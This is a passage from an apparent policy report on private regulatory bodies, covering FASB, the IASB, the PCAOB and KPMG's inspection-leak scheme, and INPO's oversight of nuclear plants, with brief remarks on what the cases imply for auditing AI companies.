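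The SEC overruled the new board within five years. In 1977 FASB decided that an oil company must deduct the cost of a dry well from profit immediately. Smaller exploration companies had been treating dry wells as part of the cost of finding productive ones, which kept early profits higher. They argued that the change would make it harder to raise money, and the Departments of Energy and Justice also had doubts. In August 1978 the SEC allowed both methods. FASB suspended its requirement a few months later, and oil companies can still choose between the two. The SEC has said that it rarely refuses a FASB standard, partly because it respects FASB's independence. Another likely reason is that FASB knows roughly what the SEC will accept before FASB votes.

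### Recognition and the compulsory fee

Enron, an energy-trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships, partly by exploiting accounting rules and partly by breaking them. Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which for the first time set conditions for recognizing a private accounting board. Under section 108, the SEC may treat a body's standards as "generally accepted" for the securities laws if the body:

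- is a private entity;
- has trustees who serve the public interest, most of whom neither work for an audit firm nor did so in the previous two years;
- receives its funding through the fee in section 109;
- has procedures for deciding promptly, by majority vote, on changes that new business practices require;
- considers the need to keep standards current and how far international convergence is necessary or appropriate.

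The SEC must also find that the body can improve financial reporting and investor protection. On April 25, 2003, it found that FASB and its foundation met the test. Companies that file accounts with the SEC must therefore follow FASB's standards unless the SEC directs otherwise. The SEC issued this decision as a policy statement, which, unlike an ordinary agency rule, does not require notice and public comment.

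The SEC kept several ways to influence FASB. It expects the foundation to consult it before appointing anyone to either body, though the foundation makes the final choice. SEC staff can refer problems to FASB and expect a timely answer. The SEC promised not to dictate the outcome of projects as long as FASB's decisions protect investors, but the SEC judges whether they do. It can also revise its recognition of FASB, recognize a second body, or write a standard itself, because section 108(c) leaves its authority intact.

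Before Section 109 of the Act, FASB relied on voluntary contributions from companies and audit firms, and on sales of its publications. An email that came to light in 2002 showed the danger of relying on voluntary contributions. The trustees of the international accounting board had asked Enron for $500,000 over five years, and an Enron executive wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the people in charge. Enron never made the donation. Section 109 requires companies with publicly traded securities to pay an annual fee based on their size. The SEC has explained that the fee is meant to be an independent and stable source of money, that it cannot exceed the standard-setter's "recoverable budget expenses", and that the SEC reviews it. Companies can no longer stop paying because they dislike a standard, but the SEC has gained a say over the budget.

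### How international standards become European law

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) began in London in 2001, replacing a committee that national accountancy bodies had set up in 1973. No state gave it power to make rules. It built entrepreneurial authority by writing the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which governments then chose to adopt. More than 140 jurisdictions now use them, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the IASB's parent, the IFRS Foundation.

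The European Union is the most important of these adopters. Regulation 1606/2002 required listed companies to use international standards in their group accounts from 2005, but the EU decides separately whether to adopt each standard the IASB writes. A private advisory group, EFRAG, first gives a technical opinion. Representatives of the member states then vote, the European Parliament and the Council can object, and the European Commission turns the standard into law. To qualify, a standard must be compatible with a true and fair view of a company's finances, serve the "European public good" and produce understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable information. In the United States, by contrast, the SEC recognizes the standard-setting board, and the board's later standards apply automatically unless the SEC steps in.

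The EU can also adopt a standard but leave out parts of it, which is called a carve-out. French banks disliked the IASB's standard on financial instruments, IAS 39, because it would make their reported results more volatile, and in 2003 President Jacques Chirac raised their objections with the Commission. In November 2004 the Commission adopted IAS 39 without two sets of provisions. The IASB rewrote one set to the EU's satisfaction the next year, but the other, on hedging, stayed out. Because a carve-out undermines the goal of a single set of standards for the whole world, even the threat of one gives the EU leverage over the IASB.

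### The stock-option fight, 1993–2004

FASB proposed in June 1993 that companies record the value of stock options as an expense. Technology companies, which paid much of their staff in options, objected that no cash left the business. They also argued that the pricing formulas were designed for short-lived, tradable options and would overstate the value of options that employees could not sell. The second objection had some merit, but it justified a lower estimate, not the zero that the 1972 rule usually produced. Employees accepted options in place of wages, so the options were worth something to them, and shareholders bore the cost because they would own a smaller part of the company.

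After failing to persuade the board, the companies turned to Congress. On May 3, 1994, the Senate voted 88–9 for Joseph Lieberman's nonbinding resolution against the proposal. That October, Lieberman introduced a bill to require SEC approval of every new FASB standard. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, urged the board to retreat, which he later called probably his biggest mistake in the job. In December 1994, FASB gave up the requirement. The standard it issued in October 1995, by a 5–2 vote, encouraged companies to record the expense but let them disclose it in a footnote instead. FASB explained in the standard that the dispute had come to threaten private standard-setting. By early 2002, only two companies in the S&P 500, Boeing and Winn-Dixie, had chosen to record the expense.

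After Enron and other scandals, FASB reopened the question in March 2003. The House of Representatives voted 312–111 in July 2004 for a bill that would have limited the expense to options held by a company's five best-paid executives. But Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate's banking committee, opposed intervening, and the bill died. FASB issued the requirement in December 2004. Analysts at Bear Stearns, an investment bank, estimated that the requirement would have cut 2004 profits by about 5 percent for the S&P 500 and 22 percent for the Nasdaq 100, where technology companies are concentrated.

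Several things had changed since 1994, so it is hard to say which of them saved the standard. FASB no longer depended on donations, hundreds of companies had begun recording the expense voluntarily, and the IASB had adopted its own requirement in February 2004. The scandals probably mattered most, because they made it politically riskier to vote for higher reported profits. The House vote also suggests that independent funding protects a board only against pressure on its income, since a legislature can still rewrite the board's rules.

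### The banks and fair value, 2008–2009

Fair-value accounting requires a company to report an asset at roughly the price it would sell for now. When trading in mortgage securities dried up in 2008, banks had to report large losses on assets that many of them did not intend to sell. They argued that panic prices were a poor guide for investors to what the assets would eventually pay, and that the losses used up the capital that regulators required, which could force more sales and push prices down further.

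European banks got relief first. IASB rules did not let a bank move an asset out of its trading category, where every fall in price reduced profit. American rules allowed it in rare circumstances, and on October 7, 2008, the EU's finance ministers called for equal treatment. The European Commission was prepared to drop the relevant provisions from EU law if the IASB did not act. On October 13 the IASB changed the rule by eleven votes to two, after its trustees had let it skip its usual public consultation. Banks could backdate the move to July 1, before some of the worst falls. The official reason for the hurry was to match American practice, but the two dissenters objected that the change did not truly match it. The Commission made the amendment EU law two days later.

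Deutsche Bank used the new rule to move about €25 billion of assets, which kept €845 million of losses out of its results for the quarter. It reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million instead of a loss of about €750 million. In a study of 219 European banks, the accounting researcher Peter Fiechter (2011) found that about a third used the option, which noticeably improved their reported profitability and capital.

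American banks won their changes the following spring. On March 12, 2009, a House subcommittee questioned FASB's chairman, Robert Herz. The subcommittee's chairman, Paul Kanjorski, warned that Congress would act if the standard-setters did not. Two House members had just introduced a bill to give a new federal board oversight of accounting standards. Herz agreed to have new guidance ready within three weeks. FASB published its proposals within days, took comments for about two weeks, and voted on April 2.

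All five members approved guidance that gave banks more room to use their own estimates when there was little trading. A second change, on impairments, passed by three votes to two. Suppose a bank bought a bond for $100, the market price fell to $60 and the bank expected borrowers' defaults to cost it $10. Before the change, if the fall was more than temporary, the full $40 reduced the bank's profit. After the change, only the $10 reduced profit, as long as the bank did not intend to sell the bond and was unlikely to have to. The other $30 still reduced shareholders' equity on the balance sheet.

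The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2009 that 31 financial firms and trade groups had spent $27.6 million in the first quarter lobbying Washington on this rule and other matters. How much of that went to lobbying on accounting is unknown. The same firms and groups had also given $286,000 to the campaigns of legislators on the committee concerned. Wells Fargo alone gained $4.4 billion in capital from the changes to the rule.

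Whether this was capture depends on how one defines the public interest. The statute that lets the SEC recognize FASB refers to protecting investors, and many investors opposed the changes because they wanted to see the market prices. By that measure, the episode comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because the industry wanted the shift, worked for it and got it. But members of Congress also worried that the banking system would collapse, and preventing that is in the public interest too. *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (Laux and Leuz, 2010) found little evidence that fair-value accounting had made the crisis much worse, which weakens the banks' argument without disproving it.

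In this dispute in both countries, and in the fight over options, the affected firms had more success with politicians than with the board. They used the public backstop, which is meant to protect the public from a captured private body, to overrule a body they had failed to persuade.

The IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent, tightened its links with governments after October 2008. In 2009 it set up a Monitoring Board of public authorities, whose members include the SEC, the European Commission and Japan's financial regulator. The Monitoring Board oversees the foundation's trustees and approves their appointment, but it does not approve standards. In 2026 it approved Steven Maijoor, a Dutch central banker, as the trustees' next chair (IFRS Foundation, 2026).

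### Who shapes the standards in ordinary times

Congress never votes on most accounting standards. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied ordinary standard-setting, partly by surveying companies' finance executives in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They found that American and British companies had more influence on the IASB than French and German ones. Size and technical knowledge helped, but they attributed much of the difference to how well national institutions fit the international one. The United States and Britain each had a single, strong private standard-setter through which companies learned of plans early and presented a unified position. France and Germany had newer or more fragmented systems.

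Early information matters because a proposal becomes harder to change with each draft. By the time a board asks for public comments, it has usually settled the main choices, as FINRA has when it files a rule with the SEC. Büthe and Mattli relied heavily on executives' reports of their own influence, which executives may misjudge. But their results fit the events of October 2008, when continental banks with little influence inside the IASB had good reason to go through their governments.

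The accounting scholar Karthik Ramanna was more pessimistic in *Political Standards* (2015), calling accounting a "thin political market". He meant that the few people who understand a rule well are mostly those with a stake in it, while the general public bears much of the cost without noticing. One of his cases concerned goodwill, the amount a company pays for another business beyond the value of that business's identifiable assets. In 1999 FASB proposed to abolish a method that let many merging companies avoid recording goodwill. Companies would have had to record it and charge it against profit over up to 20 years. After pressure from Congress, FASB dropped the yearly charge in 2001. After that, companies had to write goodwill down only if a test based on their own estimates showed that it had lost value.

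Ramanna used campaign contributions to link companies that had defended the old method to the members of Congress who pressed FASB. Among those companies, the ones with more room to manipulate the new test were more likely to support it. This is stronger evidence than a list of who benefited, because it connects specific companies to the pressure on FASB. It is still a correlation, and a legislator might have defended a large local employer without any donation.

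Abigail Allen and Ramanna (2013) found that FASB members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose fair-value methods. This can happen without lobbying, because people who have spent their careers trading assets may think that market prices are the best measure of value. Barring members from holding industry jobs while they serve does not prevent this influence, and excluding everyone who has held such a job would deprive the board of much of its expertise.

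### How auditors lost the power to police themselves

Auditors check whether a company's accounts follow the accounting standards. Before 2002 they largely regulated themselves. The AICPA wrote the rules for audits, and the large firms reviewed one another's work every three years. The Public Oversight Board, a private body with independent members, oversaw these peer reviews, but the profession funded it. After the SEC asked the board for special reviews of whether firms were breaking the rules on independence from clients, the AICPA's section for firms with listed clients refused in May 2000 to pay for them.

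The Enron scandal discredited what was left of the system. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. Shortly after Enron's bankruptcy, another large firm, Deloitte & Touche, published a peer review that passed Andersen's quality controls.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved these tasks to a new nonprofit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards and inspects and disciplines audit firms. The SEC approves the board's rules and budget and appoints its five members, no more than two of whom may be or have been certified public accountants. The act, *Public Law 107-204* (2002), defined an audit as an examination under the rules of the PCAOB or the SEC, and let the profession's own standards apply only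 until new rules replaced them. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It is funded by compulsory fees on companies and, since 2010, on brokers, so no audit firm can withhold its funding.

Some evidence suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful. Several countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies according to whether the PCAOB could inspect them. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, though countries that blocked inspectors may also differ in other ways.

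Inspections depend on surprise, however, and KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, learned in advance which of its audits would be inspected. The PCAOB examines only a sample of each firm's audits and keeps its choices secret until shortly beforehand. In 2014, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 28 of the 52 KPMG audits they examined. In 2015, KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB's inspection staff, and he brought a confidential list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. For the next two years, Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG, leaked further lists through a former colleague who had moved there. KPMG staff then went back over the selected audits and improved the paperwork before the inspectors came.

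The scheme ended in February 2017, when a KPMG partner learned that her audit was on the list and reported the scheme. The firm dismissed several senior partners and in 2019 paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered its auditors' cheating on training exams. A jury convicted Wada and a former KPMG partner of fraud. Prosecutors later abandoned those convictions because an appeals court had ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans are not "property" under the fraud laws.

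The firm exploited the fact that the people best qualified to inspect an auditor can usually earn more working for one. It had no control over the PCAOB's board, rules or budget, and none of the PCAOB's formal safeguards failed. External audits of AI companies could face the same pay gap. Longer waiting periods before inspectors may join audit firms would help, but could also make it harder to recruit good inspectors.

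### The boards in 2026

Hillary Salo will become FASB's chair in July 2027 (Cohn 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*). The Financial Accounting Foundation has also appointed a Disney executive, Brent Woodford, to the board (Umesh 2026, *FAF appoints Disney executive Brent Woodford to FASB*). The current chair, Richard Jones, is planning for the likelihood that companies will be able to report every six months instead of every quarter (Cohn 2026, *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual reporting*). The SEC decides how often companies report, and FASB has to adapt its work to that decision.

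The IASB has a harder time raising money, because no statute makes anyone pay for it. The IFRS Foundation (2025) reported that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require IASB standards contribute to the board's costs, and that some had recently reduced or ended their payments. The European Commission is one of the steadier contributors, with an annual grant from the EU budget. The foundation had income of £66.1 million in 2025 and reserves of £49.2 million, enough for about nine months of spending. These figures also cover a second board, which writes sustainability reporting standards. Staff cuts helped return the foundation to a surplus, but it acknowledged that it needs a new funding model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026).

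In August, the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced a five-year plan to draw on the IASB's reserves for now, charge more for its intellectual property and seek contributions from capital market participants. It also expects to cut each of its boards from 14 members to 10 by 2028. Companies and audit firms already contribute, so the plan could make the IASB more dependent on those who use its rules. FASB, by contrast, moved away from voluntary funding in 2002. The foundation argues that a wide range of contributors prevents undue influence. That is plausible if each gives a small share, but the email about Enron's donation shows that some may expect influence in return.

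The SEC has used the IASB's weak funding as leverage. Since 2007 it has let foreign companies listed in the United States report under the IASB's standards without reconciling their figures to American rules. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility* lists Shell and Rio Tinto among the companies that benefit. In September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, warned that the agency might review that decision if the IASB did not receive full, stable funding. He also urged the foundation to put financial accounting ahead of "specious and speculative issues", according to Linklaters' *SEC Could Reconsider Whether Non-U.S. IFRS Issuers Must Reconcile to U.S. GAAP*. The SEC had already cited stable funding as a consideration in 2007, but the warning also let one government pressure a body that serves many countries over its priorities.

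The PCAOB is shrinking under closer political control. In 2025 the House passed a provision to abolish it and move its work into the SEC. The provision failed only because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The SEC then replaced the board's leadership and approved a smaller budget. The PCAOB has set its 2027 budget at $350 million, subject to SEC approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), compared with about $400 million in 2025. Its five-year plan directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage.

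The PCAOB has also proposed rescinding some of the quality-control rules it adopted in 2024, including one that made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

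Audit firms want to keep some of the post-Enron rules. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the SEC plans to ease some of these rules, and that the firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees they could lose as a result. This is consistent with Stigler's view of regulation, since a rule that requires companies to buy more auditing also creates business for auditors.

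## Why did nuclear operators obey INPO, a body no law made them join?

Early on March 28, 1979, the water supply to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency water supply. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again.

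A similar valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so the fuel survived. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. It concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse. It blamed the operators' training, the utility, the manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. It also criticized the assumption that a plant was safe if it met the regulations, and wanted the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities had already decided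 to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit in Atlanta. They did so without federal direction, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), and the commission then named INPO as a possible body to set standards and evaluate plants.

INPO's authority was therefore entrepreneurial. Fewer than a third of securities dealers had joined their voluntary body of 1936, but every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant joined INPO and stayed.

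### How INPO judges a plant

The NRC checks whether a plant complies with its license and federal rules. INPO compares the plant with the industry's best practice, which is usually a higher standard. INPO described its methods in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO and its members together write its main standards, called performance objectives and criteria, which cover 15 areas of a plant's work.

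An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. Every second visit is a full peer review, in which 18 to 25 experts, some from other utilities, watch people work. They put the control room crew through simulated emergencies and, where they can, observe refueling, startups and drills. The plant receives an overall score from 1 (best) to 5. The team presents the results to the utility's chief executive in person, often adding impressions it cannot yet prove, so that the company can act before performance drops. Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's data for early signs of decline.

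INPO's plant scores are confidential, but other chief executives learn of them. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's study of INPO's first decade, describes meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives the latest rating of each plant by name. In 2010 Claims Journal reported that attendance at the meeting on evaluations was mandatory, and that executives of poorly performing plants had to tell their peers what they were doing about it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew how his company's two reactors were doing, but was less sure about its coal plants.

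INPO also circulates incident reports, which nobody did after the 1977 event at Davis-Besse. Members must promptly send it details of what went wrong. If INPO finds a pattern, it issues recommendations to every plant, and the most serious become standards for later evaluations.

If a member ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive approaches the member's chief executive and then its board of directors. The last step is to suspend its membership. INPO cannot fine anyone or shut down a reactor.

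On paper, INPO looks easier to capture than FINRA, so something other than formal independence must explain its strictness. Its board consists of utility chief executives and its own chief executive, and outsiders sit only on an advisory council. No agency approves its standards. Utility dues cover nearly all of its budget of about $110 million, and about a third of its technical staff are on loan from the industry.

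### Why the utilities wanted a strict inspector

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees argues that utilities obeyed INPO because, after Three Mile Island, they believed another serious accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. An owner of one reactor out of 95 can expect nearly all such accidents to start at someone else's plant, so it has good reason to want the other owners inspected.

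However, a shared fate is not enough to make a company behave well, because each utility would gain most if the others spent heavily on safety while it saved money. INPO's evaluations let the other utilities see when one was endangering them by saving money this way. It also helped that the utilities were few and had little reason to keep secrets from one another, because most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) drew lessons from nuclear power for AI developers, who may not share a fate to the same degree.

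A poor INPO evaluation could raise what a utility paid for insurance. The owner of Three Mile Island had $300 million of property insurance for a cleanup that cost about $1 billion. Utilities responded by setting up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers. NEIL receives INPO's evaluation reports, and the findings affect what members pay. Utilities cannot easily go without this insurance, because the NRC generally requires $1.06 billion of property insurance for each large reactor site.

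The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers damage to the public. Each large plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent, in yearly instalments. The pool comes to roughly $16 billion. A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The act may help keep members interested in one another's safety today, but it explains little about why they founded INPO. In 1979 the maximum contribution was only $5 million per reactor, and Congress did not raise it to $63 million until 1988.

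The NRC also gave utilities a reason to obey INPO. If self-regulation failed, they could expect stricter federal rules, and the NRC could close a plant that ignored INPO's warnings. When INPO finds something a utility must report by law, it tells the utility. If the utility does not report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of it. Rees considered the NRC's presence essential to INPO's influence, and the events at Peach Bottom support his view.

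### Peach Bottom, 1984–1988

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO's dealings with the company are unusually well documented because INPO's president, Zack Pate, described them in a letter to the company's board on January 11, 1988. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's evaluators found declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's top executives that the problems included weak supervision and poor support from headquarters. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest score. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Management was defensive, so he wrote again, and in April 1986 he met the chief executive and Austin privately. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. At its next evaluation,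 INPO found some improvement and gave the plant a 4.

On March 31, 1987, less than five months after INPO presented that result, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They reported the sleeping to management and, when nothing changed, went to the NRC. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's own inspections had led to the discovery.

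The company then asked INPO to form a panel of executives from other utilities to advise on its recovery. In August 1987 the company submitted a plan to the NRC without first reviewing it properly with the panel. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements would not last because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. The company's executives continued to insist that the trouble was confined to Peach Bottom, but the NRC's commissioners rejected that view at a public meeting.

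In December Pate asked to see the company's internal investigation. Austin resisted but eventually let one INPO manager read it at headquarters. The file was about seven inches thick and had no summary or conclusions. In interviews, witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. They also described video games, rubber band fights and the crew laughing as they threw a quality inspector out of the room.

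In his January 1988 letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and the plant manager had lost their jobs, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He wanted the company to bring in enough outsiders to change how it managed nuclear power, and said hiring one senior executive would not achieve that. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the heads of the NRC.

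When Austin forwarded the letter on January 29, he said it raised "no new substantive issues", though he accepted that management was responsible. He resigned on February 3, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local group critical of the industry. A new chairman and chief executive, Joseph Paquette, later reported to the NRC on the recovery. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, which it described as its largest fine ever for a utility (NRC 1988). The first reactor did not restart until 1989.

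INPO identified the failure at headquarters early and kept pressing when the company wanted to blame the operators, and the case is often cited as proof of its power. But INPO had warned the company for more than two years before the shutdown without getting the changes it wanted. By January 1988 the reactors had been idle for nine months, which reportedly cost the company $58 million in 1987, and the NRC had to approve any restart. INPO's demand for new leadership succeeded under those conditions, and it is hard to say whether the same demand would have succeeded in 1986, before the shutdown.

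### How training became partly a delegated task

INPO's training program gave it a role in federal regulation. INPO began accrediting utilities' training courses in the early 1980s, and in 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training. The NRC responded in 1985 with a policy statement that endorsed INPO's program and put off writing a rule. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required binding instructions, which the policy statement did not provide. The NRC adopted its training rule in 1993.

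The rule requires plants to analyze what each job demands, train people for it and test whether they have learned it. A utility can satisfy the NRC through accreditation, so the NRC "recognizes" INPO's program in the sense used in this report. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that accreditation is the only INPO activity directly tied to NRC regulation.

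INPO staff examine the courses, but the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. The board has 16 to 24 members, some of whom the NRC nominated. Five members sit on each case, including at least three who don't work for a nuclear utility. They renew accreditation every six years and can put a program on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Outsiders therefore have a majority in accreditation, the part of INPO's work that carries legal weight, but no vote on its standards for running a plant.

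The NRC can observe the board's sessions and checks each year that the process still meets the purpose of the rule. It can also still review training itself, and in July it published draft guidance for its staff on how to do so (NRC, 2026). If the NRC stopped accepting accreditation, utilities would still have to meet the rule, and INPO would keep its evaluations and its members.

### How much of the improvement is due to INPO

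American reactors now run far better than they did in 1979. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. By INPO's closely related measure, the median was above 93 percent at the end of 2024. The average yearly radiation dose to each reactor's workforce has fallen by more than 80 percent since 1980.

Evidence on accident risk is better for the period since 2000, when the NRC introduced its current inspection system. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King 2026) reports that accident precursors, events or faults that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage, fell by about 60 percent over that period. Emergency shutdowns (scrams) roughly halved, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. The closure of 13 reactors does not explain these trends, because the figures per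 reactor show essentially the same decline. For 2025, the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

INPO probably deserves part of the credit for the later gains, but nobody can say how much. Every operator joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also rewrote its requirements for control rooms, operator training and emergency procedures after the accident. King credits the gains to many factors, including modified equipment and better maintenance. INPO may have helped with maintenance in particular, since its evaluators examine it closely. NRC Commissioner Weaver also cites the backup equipment that plants added after the 2011 Fukushima accident (*Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

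Market changes also make it hard to isolate INPO's effect. Output rose more in the 1990s than in INPO's first decade, and late in the 1990s some states began to let plants sell power at market prices. Owners that had been able to pass the cost of an idle reactor on to their customers now lost the income. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that this change and the consolidation of ownership were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly through fewer and shorter outages. Output is not the same as safety, but utility executives often cite it as evidence for INPO, and that argument needs to allow for the change in incentives.

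### Davis-Besse again, and the objection to secrecy

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through cracks and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the pressure. If it had burst, the plant would have relied on its emergency cooling.

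The corrosion had been developing for years, and rust had repeatedly clogged air filters in the building. INPO had been evaluating the plant throughout that time. The NRC did no better. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down for an inspection by December 31, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner, FirstEnergy, the expense. FirstEnergy later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections.

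The case counts seriously against INPO's methods, which depend on noticing a bad culture before it damages equipment. INPO published principles for a strong safety culture in 2004, partly in response. It also runs reviews specifically for boric acid corrosion.

Critics of INPO object that the public cannot tell whether it missed warning signs or a utility ignored them. People who live near a plant do not know INPO's score for it, and independent researchers cannot check whether low scores predict trouble. A federal appeals court strengthened this secrecy in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). A group had requested INPO reports that the NRC held, and the court ruled that the agency could withhold information a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish.

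INPO replies that plant staff speak frankly only if they trust it to keep what they say private and use it constructively. That is a good reason to protect interviews and incident reports. If any admission could end up in a lawsuit or a newspaper, people would admit less, and other plants would not learn from their mistakes. It is a weaker reason to keep overall scores secret, because the NRC publishes its assessment of every plant and still gets the information it needs. Evaluators might hesitate to give a 5 if the score could move a company's share price, but that risk has to be weighed against the example of Peach Bottom, where the company endured years of private criticism without much difficulty.

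### New reactor companies and fewer public inspections

INPO's universal membership came into question in 2026. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several reactor startups were reluctant to join. Of the nine companies in an Energy Department program to build test reactors quickly, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's program for suppliers. Aalo Atomics thought it "too early" to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. Oklo hoped to join the supplier program as early as 2026, and two others said they might take part in INPO's programs.

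These answers do not amount to a boycott. Supplier status also differs from the full membership that operators hold, and many of the companies are years away from generating electricity. In July TerraPower, which is building a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member.

Still, the pressures that made the utilities cooperate are weaker for some newcomers. The newcomers compete with one another over designs, and Place told Gallier that INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements so it could talk to some of them. A startup with one small reactor has less to lose from an industry-wide shutdown than a utility with a fleet. The Price-Anderson pool covers only reactors of at least 100 megawatts, so operators of smaller ones would owe nothing for an accident elsewhere. Companies that build under the Energy Department's authority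 also do not need an NRC license at first, and INPO had not decided what role to play at those sites. The established operators would still share the damage to the industry's reputation from an accident at a newcomer's reactor.

The NRC is reducing its own inspections. Its commissioners voted on March 25 for changes that, together with earlier and planned ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. This lowers the total for a typical two-reactor site from about 2,000 hours a year to about 1,250. Wilkins wrote in *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* that the cutbacks had put INPO in charge of regulations the NRC used to handle.

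The NRC's documents do not support that claim. The commission's decision, set out for the staff in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), transfers no task to INPO. It mentions INPO once, to order a review of the two bodies' cooperation agreement after an assessment due in December 2028. Wilkins relied on a former NRC official who had told Camacho that the NRC "delegated" some authority over training to INPO, but that arrangement is decades old.

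The cuts increase the industry's responsibility in practice. Marzano (2026) wrote in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014* that they mean greater reliance on plant owners to find and fix their own problems, and he proposed the review of the agreement for that reason. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended many of the agency's planned changes by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. Crowell had written in March, in *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, that INPO's work complements the NRC's independent inspections and should not be seen as replacing them.

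Some of the reductions apply to inspections for the kind of hidden damage that went unnoticed at Davis-Besse. The staff proposed spending fewer hours checking for boric acid corrosion. Marzano and Crowell wanted engineering inspections, which look for weaknesses before equipment fails, to remain annual, but the commission chose to hold the main team inspection every three years. Crowell also recalled a lesson from Three Mile Island, that the NRC had been too busy licensing new plants to pay enough attention to the ones already running. Under the March decision, the staff must prepare inspectors for licensing work as the agency moves resources away from oversight.

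## How did ICANN come to run internet names without a government above it?

ICANN, a nonprofit in Los Angeles, decides which endings internet names can have, such as .com or .org, and sets the terms on which companies may sell names under most of them. No public regulator can step in if ICANN fails, whereas the NRC can still inspect a reactor and shut it down if INPO fails. The US government supervised ICANN for its first eighteen years and then deliberately gave up the role.

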